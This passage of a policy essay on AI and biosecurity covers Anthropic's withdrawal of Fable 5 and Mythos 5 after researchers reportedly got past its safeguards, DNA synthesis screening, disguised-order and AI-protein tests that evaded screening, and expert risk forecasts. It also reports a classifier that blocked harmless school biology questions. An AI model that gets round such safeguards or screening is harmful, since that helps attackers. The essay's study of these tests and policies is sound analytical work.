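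The five cases involved working scientists, several with state support. None involved the attacker Amodei fears most, an untrained loner guided through the whole process by a model. Anthropic chose the cases as illustrations, so its records may still include such loners. Still, a safeguard designed to keep known weapons from novices did little in three of the five cases that the company thought most worth publishing.

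### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government also restricted who could use them by placing both under export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone.

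Anthropic says the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. The concern was therefore computer security, not the biology block.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration. If those results are right, the marginal risk was close to zero, and withdrawing the models took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials on 12 June couldn't have known what its tests would show. A breach that exposes something trivial can also be the first sign of a more serious one, so a short pause to investigate was defensible, though it is less clear why it had to cover every use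 of both models.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline for its users. Mythos 5 came back more gradually. Some American organisations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but the news site DIGIT reported that Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad. These partners were supposed to be using the model to repair important software.

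After the episode, Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 further by training a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine programming. In September the company partly relaxed the restrictions, openly permitting most of what had alarmed the government in June: Fable 5.1 could look for software flaws, though not write code to exploit them.

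Anthropic concluded that companies and governments need a common way to judge how serious a bypass is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began to draft a scale with four measures: how far the bypass takes someone beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have prevented the suspension, provided someone other than the developer did the scoring.

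### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice. It cites the action against Anthropic and OpenAI's limited initial release of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested.

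The case for calling this licensing is fairly strong. A company that knows the government can shut down its model overnight has good reason to seek approval first, even if the order says doing so is voluntary. Anthropic waited for the government's approval before it restored Mythos 5 to American customers, and agreed to give officials more access to future models before release. However, no statute requires permission, the controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, and the government may simply have been reacting to one alarming report.

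The missing procedure matters more than the dispute over the word. A normal licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration would not disclose how its framework operates. Companies therefore face much of the burden of licensing without its usual protections. Anthropic asked for a "durable, transparent process" written into law and applied equally to every leading developer, which would also stop officials from favouring one company over another.

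The government had withdrawn a model over a minor problem in computer security but left safeguards against biological misuse, which is far deadlier, to the companies' discretion. Tom Inglesby, the biosecurity expert who had estimated the risk of accidents in flu research, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the five cases but pointed out that it had done so voluntarily. In September, he said, no American policy required developers to assess their models for serious biological risks.

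### Known costs and unknown benefits

Many of the harms from these restrictions are visible. A classifier blocked 15 out of 15 school biology questions, biologists waited months for a way to apply for the full model, and customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The largest harm may be the research that never happened. Researchers could estimate this by comparing similar laboratories inside and outside a verification programme.

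Nobody knows how many attacks the restrictions prevented. The number may well be zero, since such attacks were already very rare. A blocked request doesn't show what its sender would have done with the answer, and someone who never tried because of the safeguards leaves no record. The five cases don't show that any attacks were prevented either, since Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them was an attack.

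Outsiders also have few ways to check how dangerous the unrestricted model would be. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk, objects that the assessment relies largely on subjective evidence. For some other risks, Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model, but it disclosed no such review for chemical and biological weapons. The critique recommends one, partly because Anthropic's confidence in its own assessment had fallen. An independent group could also test how many dangerous requests the classifier catches and examine a sample of those it blocks. This would replace the invented 95 per cent and 1 per cent with measurements, though it still wouldn't show how many attackers there are.

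## Which policies follow from each view

Controlling who may use an AI model affects only one of the things an attacker needs. Governments can also limit what scientists publish, check who buys DNA, stockpile masks, or investigate people who seem to be planning an attack. The table shows how a consistent supporter of each view would judge seven measures, though people who share a view often differ on details. In the table, "policing of intent" means finding and stopping people who want to cause mass harm.

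| Measure | Knowledge is not the hazard | A few enabled people are enough | Build defences while capability spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication limits | Opposed | Required | Accepted as temporary |
| Restricted training data | Opposed | Required | Accepted as temporary |
| Model access controls | Opposed | Required | Accepted as temporary |
| Licensing of frontier models | Opposed | Required | Opposed |
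| Gene synthesis screening | Required | Required | Required |
| Defensive investment | Required | Required | Required |
| Policing of intent | Required | Required | Required |

The "required" restrictions in the second column are narrower than they may sound. Amodei rejects Joy's idea of giving up whole fields, so someone who shares Amodei's fears might limit publication only of the few results that help attackers much more than defenders, such as a method for making mirror bacteria. The first column also has exceptions. Deutsch, for instance, allowed that a moratorium on making viruses more dangerous might sometimes be right.

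The third view's opposition to licensing is the least certain entry. Kapoor and Narayanan clearly object to licences. Toner's argument doesn't depend on them, because developers already keep their newest models private for a while. But someone who agrees with her might want the government to be able to forbid a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights if they expected that to happen soon. Amodei wants governments to have a power like this, which would be close to a licence requirement for the largest developers.

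People who oppose restricting knowledge can consistently require DNA screening, because screening controls a material. Howard wanted governments to secure the places where information becomes a physical threat. Some scientists regard screening rules as largely for show because universities already supervise research, but that supervision doesn't cover buyers outside universities.

Under all three views, the police should investigate people who plan attacks, but the views differ on how many innocent people the police may watch to find them. *my best 11,600-word guess*, an essay on the history of biological weapons, describes a 2018 plot in Cologne. The CIA told German authorities that a man had ordered thousands of castor beans, the source of the poison ricin, and they stopped him before he could attack. The case shows that watching materials can also help the police discover intent.

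### How gene synthesis screening works

Biologists order DNA online by sending a company a file containing the genetic sequence they want, and the company makes the molecule and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists in New York State used ordered DNA and a published sequence to make infectious poliovirus without starting from live virus. Four years later a Guardian reporter had a tiny fragment of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how such episodes led companies to organise voluntary screening.

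A company that screens DNA orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether the match matters, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The company also confirms who the customer is and, if the sequence is worrying, checks whether that person has a legitimate use for it. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse, or contact the FBI.

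The experts are expensive, and their time takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. This puts careful companies at a price disadvantage to rivals that skip the checks. Free software has reduced this problem. One program, SecureDNA, compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This protects customers' trade secrets and stops anyone from using the database as a guide to the most dangerous sequences, an information hazard of the kind Bostrom described.

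Screening works the same way no matter how an attacker learned biology, but it does nothing about pathogens that people take from nature or a laboratory freezer.

### Two tests of the screening

In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested the system with the FBI's approval. The team placed orders with 38 companies for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, and 36 shipped it. In *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee that the team received enough to make the virus three times over. The person placing the orders used a pseudonym and falsely claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. The team concluded that nearly all the screening in use that October "failed to reject lightly disguised orders",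 according to a report carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

The industry's trade group called the test misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it replied that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members, which included 12 of the companies tested, had screened correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Esvelt's description of the customer. If the trade group is right, the test is much weaker evidence that a stranger could have bought the same DNA. But Esvelt and the trade group both wanted binding rules. Esvelt told the senators that every sale had been legal, and that the trade group had asked Congress to regulate its members because nobody could tell them which researchers and projects were legitimate.

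Receiving the DNA is also only the start of making a virus. Esvelt thinks many high school students could now do the next step, but the novices' results in the Active Site trial give some reason to doubt that.

The second test concerned AI tools that can design proteins. Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones, but a protein designed with AI may do the same job with a different sequence. In October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations showed that such designs could get past some screening tools. They did not make the proteins, so they didn't establish how many would have been harmful. They also helped write a software patch, and in a second attempt the patched tools flagged 97 per cent of the dangerous orders.

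A filter that catches 97 per cent of attempts is much more effective if companies report the orders they flag. If they only refuse those orders, a patient attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through, the attacker would need about 33 attempts on average, and all but the last would be refused. With reporting, the first refusal may lead to a visit from the FBI.

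The researchers told screening companies about the weakness before publishing, and they restricted the most sensitive details to people approved by an independent body. Officials couldn't arrange a similar compromise for the H5N1 papers in 2012. It was easier here because companies could install the patch without the details becoming public.

Google DeepMind has since built a prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats. A mark could help a DNA company trace a design to a responsible tool. But an attacker would presumably use a tool that adds no mark, so a missing mark would prove little until most legitimate designers used marks.

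### The law as of late 2026

American policy has changed repeatedly. A 2024 White House framework would have made federally funded researchers buy only from companies that said they screened, without checking that they did. President Trump cancelled it in May 2025 and gave the government about three months to replace it, but the replacement took a year and a half.

The White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main provisions. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that NIST, the standards agency, has verified, and they must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for eight years. NIST will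 also test the suppliers with disguised orders. Benchtop machines that print DNA must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy does not cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. The lone attackers whom Amodei fears most are unlikely to have federal grants, so they can still look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may decide to screen everyone, but they don't have to.

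*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, gives three American specialists' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do its part. Esvelt was glad that the government had acted at all, though he thought some of the rules left room for evasion. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, other countries, or ways of altering a pathogen that don't require ordered DNA. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

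Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier in the American market. The Senate version, introduced in January, would allow fines of up to $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Neither bill had become law when NTI urged Congress in November to combine them. Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024, and the European Union has been considering a binding law since December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign companies would have to screen if they wanted to sell in the United States.

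The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still fall short, and an attacker needs only one, so Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want to prevent outsiders from telling which suppliers are lax. Certification makes this harder because honest researchers have to know which suppliers they may use.

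### Four defences, their readiness and their cost

Defences against an outbreak work whether a terrorist, an accident or an animal started it, so they are worth having even if nobody ever attacks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that how AI could improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as how it threatens it. The four defences below are at very different stages, and their costs are rough estimates.

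**Early detection by sequencing.** Many countries already test sewage for particular viruses. In 2025 the American programme cost about $125 million a year, and the government proposed cutting its budget by four-fifths. But a test for known viruses can miss a new one. Laboratories can instead sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. The technique works, but only pilot projects use it this way. It costs more per sample because nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria and other organisms. Even a modest improvement in detection could be valuable. If infections double every week, a system that detects an outbreak when one person in 10,000 has caught the disease, rather than one in 1,000, gives more than three weeks of extra warning.

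**Air disinfection.** Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling have killed airborne germs in some hospitals and schools since the 1930s. In a Peruvian hospital, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. Tuberculosis infected 35 per cent of the animals when the lamps were off and under 10 per cent when they were on. Newer lamps emit far-UVC light, which barely penetrates skin, so they can shine directly into occupied rooms. They sell for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, lamps for ten million rooms would cost $10 billion before installation. The evidence that ultraviolet light prevents infections across a community is much weaker. A 2025 trial in Australian care homes found no clear benefit by its main measure, though another analysis suggested about 12 per cent fewer infections. People also catch diseases in rooms without lamps, so treating a few rooms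 may not help much.

**Protective equipment** is the most ready of the four, because factories already make masks that filter out most airborne particles. The difficulty is having enough of them. In March 2020 American officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion high-filtration masks, and the national stockpile held about 1 per cent of that. Reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters may be a better purchase, since they last for years. If one costs $40, a government could equip 50 million essential workers for $2 billion. It would still have to deliver the respirators, replace the filters and persuade people to wear them.

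**Fast vaccines.** A major regulator first approved a Covid vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days, and sought $3.5 billion for a five-year plan that included this goal. Nobody has yet developed a vaccine for a new disease that quickly. In August 2025 the American government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Scientists can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than any other type.

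A vaccine in 100 days wouldn't be enough by itself. If cases doubled every week, they would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling to once every four weeks, they would grow about twelvefold. These cheaper defences would therefore keep the outbreak small enough for a fast vaccine to arrive in time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat, which suggests that funding equipment would solve only part of the problem.

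### What experts think the risk is

The closest thing to a direct estimate of the risk is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) covered 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78 per cent had a doctorate and 59 per cent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

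Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then re-estimated it, assuming that AI had reached particular abilities by early 2026. In some scenarios, AI had enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make live influenza virus. For these scenarios, they also estimated the risk if AI companies kept the best models' weights private and made the models' safeguards hard to bypass, and major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

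The yearly figures in the table are the experts' medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The last column shows what each would imply if it stayed the same for ten years.

| Scenario | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
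| The same, with the package of safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The first row includes whatever help participants expected AI to provide by 2028, so it is not quite the risk without AI. They probably expected little, since most thought the listed abilities would arrive after 2030. They were badly wrong about that, because OpenAI's o3 model matched the best virology team in April 2025, before the institute had published the survey.

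The 1.5 per cent annual risk in the second row rests on experts treating a test score as a sign of how much AI could help an attacker. The Active Site trial later found no measurable benefit on its core workflow from models of about the same generation, so it would be a mistake to read the figure as the current risk. After seeing those results, most of the forecasters consulted by the Forecasting Research Institute slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's outcome better than specialists in biosecurity or virology had, so expertise in the subject does not guarantee good forecasts.

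All these figures are judgements, because no modern epidemic on this scale is known to have come from an attack. Nobody can calculate a rate from past cases or check whether 0.3 per cent is nearer the truth than 0.03. If half of all non-experts could make live influenza virus, that would surely be more alarming than a high test score, yet the experts' median estimate of the risk was slightly lower for it. The gap of a quarter of a point may be noise and is clearly too small to mean much. Some participants came from workshops on AI and biosecurity, which people who worry about the subject are more likely to attend.

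The 0.4 per cent estimate for safeguards is the most useful for policy, but also the easiest to misread. It combines DNA screening, which all three views support, with keeping model weights private, which the first view opposes. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but the estimate doesn't show how much each contributes. A supporter of open models could therefore attribute most of the reduction to screening, while Hendrycks could attribute most of it to private weights.

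The survey also leaves open how many people the epidemic would kill. An extra 1.2 percentage points of annual risk means an average of 1,200 more deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 240,000 more if it kills 20 million, so two people who accept every figure in the table could still disagree about how much freedom to give up.

### Common ground and two lasting disagreements

People who hold each of the three views support screening, defensive investment and policing of intent, but for different reasons. Those who trust the well-meaning majority like screening, for example, because it doesn't restrict knowledge. Those who fear a few attackers want it as one barrier among several. Those who favour adaptation can see it as a way to gain time. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes its purpose as "Buying time for defenses", and the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization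 and Innovation Act* calls screening a "stopgap".

This agreement exists in practice as well as in the table. Supporters of an open letter reprinted by HEAL Security are asking American legislators to make screening compulsory, and they include the chief executives of major AI companies and people sceptical about AI. The agreement would probably break down if screening became slow or expensive for ordinary scientists, which is why Joshua and colleagues include cheap, easy access for legitimate customers among their goals.

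Restrictions on publication and data divide the three views less than the table implies. Most people can accept a narrow limit that gives vetted scientists access, as the Microsoft study showed. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends a similar arrangement for biological data, among nine measures. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes building large new collections of data to help cure diseases while limiting access to the most dangerous parts (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). People will still disagree about how much to restrict, but they can change the limits later.

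Open weights are much harder to compromise on, because nobody can recall them. Howard wants the public to have the best models so that it can defend itself and no elite can monopolise them. Somebody who thinks a model could guide a novice to a pandemic virus can't accept its release before good defences exist. The third view's policy of waiting a year or so before publishing is acceptable under the second view only if the defences are ready by then, and in biology they probably won't be.

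Licensing is the other lasting disagreement. Better evidence about AI's abilities might not settle it, because Howard objected mainly to the concentration of power, a separate catastrophic risk that trials of those abilities don't measure. If a trial showed that AI made novices ten times as successful, Amodei would have a stronger case for a government power to block models, but Howard could reply that no small group should control models that powerful.

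### What does little against governments

Most of the restrictions target individuals and small groups. A government with a weapons programme can make its own DNA, employ its own virologists, and train or steal an AI model. Screening, access controls and restricted training data would therefore hardly slow a capable government. Licensing binds only companies within the licensing country's reach, and police cannot arrest another state's scientists working in their own laboratories.

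This is a serious gap, because states have built by far the largest biological weapons programmes. *my best 11,600-word guess* cites a 2025 American assessment that Russia still maintains an offensive programme. It also describes satellite images of ten new buildings at a Russian military site where researchers once worked on smallpox and Ebola as weapons. Russian officials say the site is for defence, and the images show only the outside of the buildings, so they can't settle whether that is true.

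Some measures do work against states. Export controls and inspections can slow a programme, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues. Better ways to trace a pathogen to its maker would make secret attacks riskier for governments. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes such tracing in a plan that also covers detection, response and AI governance. RAND's report similarly treats public health preparations as a deterrent, because an attack that would kill few people is hardly worth the risk of retaliation. This reasoning applies better to a government with something to lose than to a doomsday cult.

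A stockpiled vaccine is weaker protection against a government than a well-fitted respirator, because skilled scientists might alter a virus to escape the vaccine.
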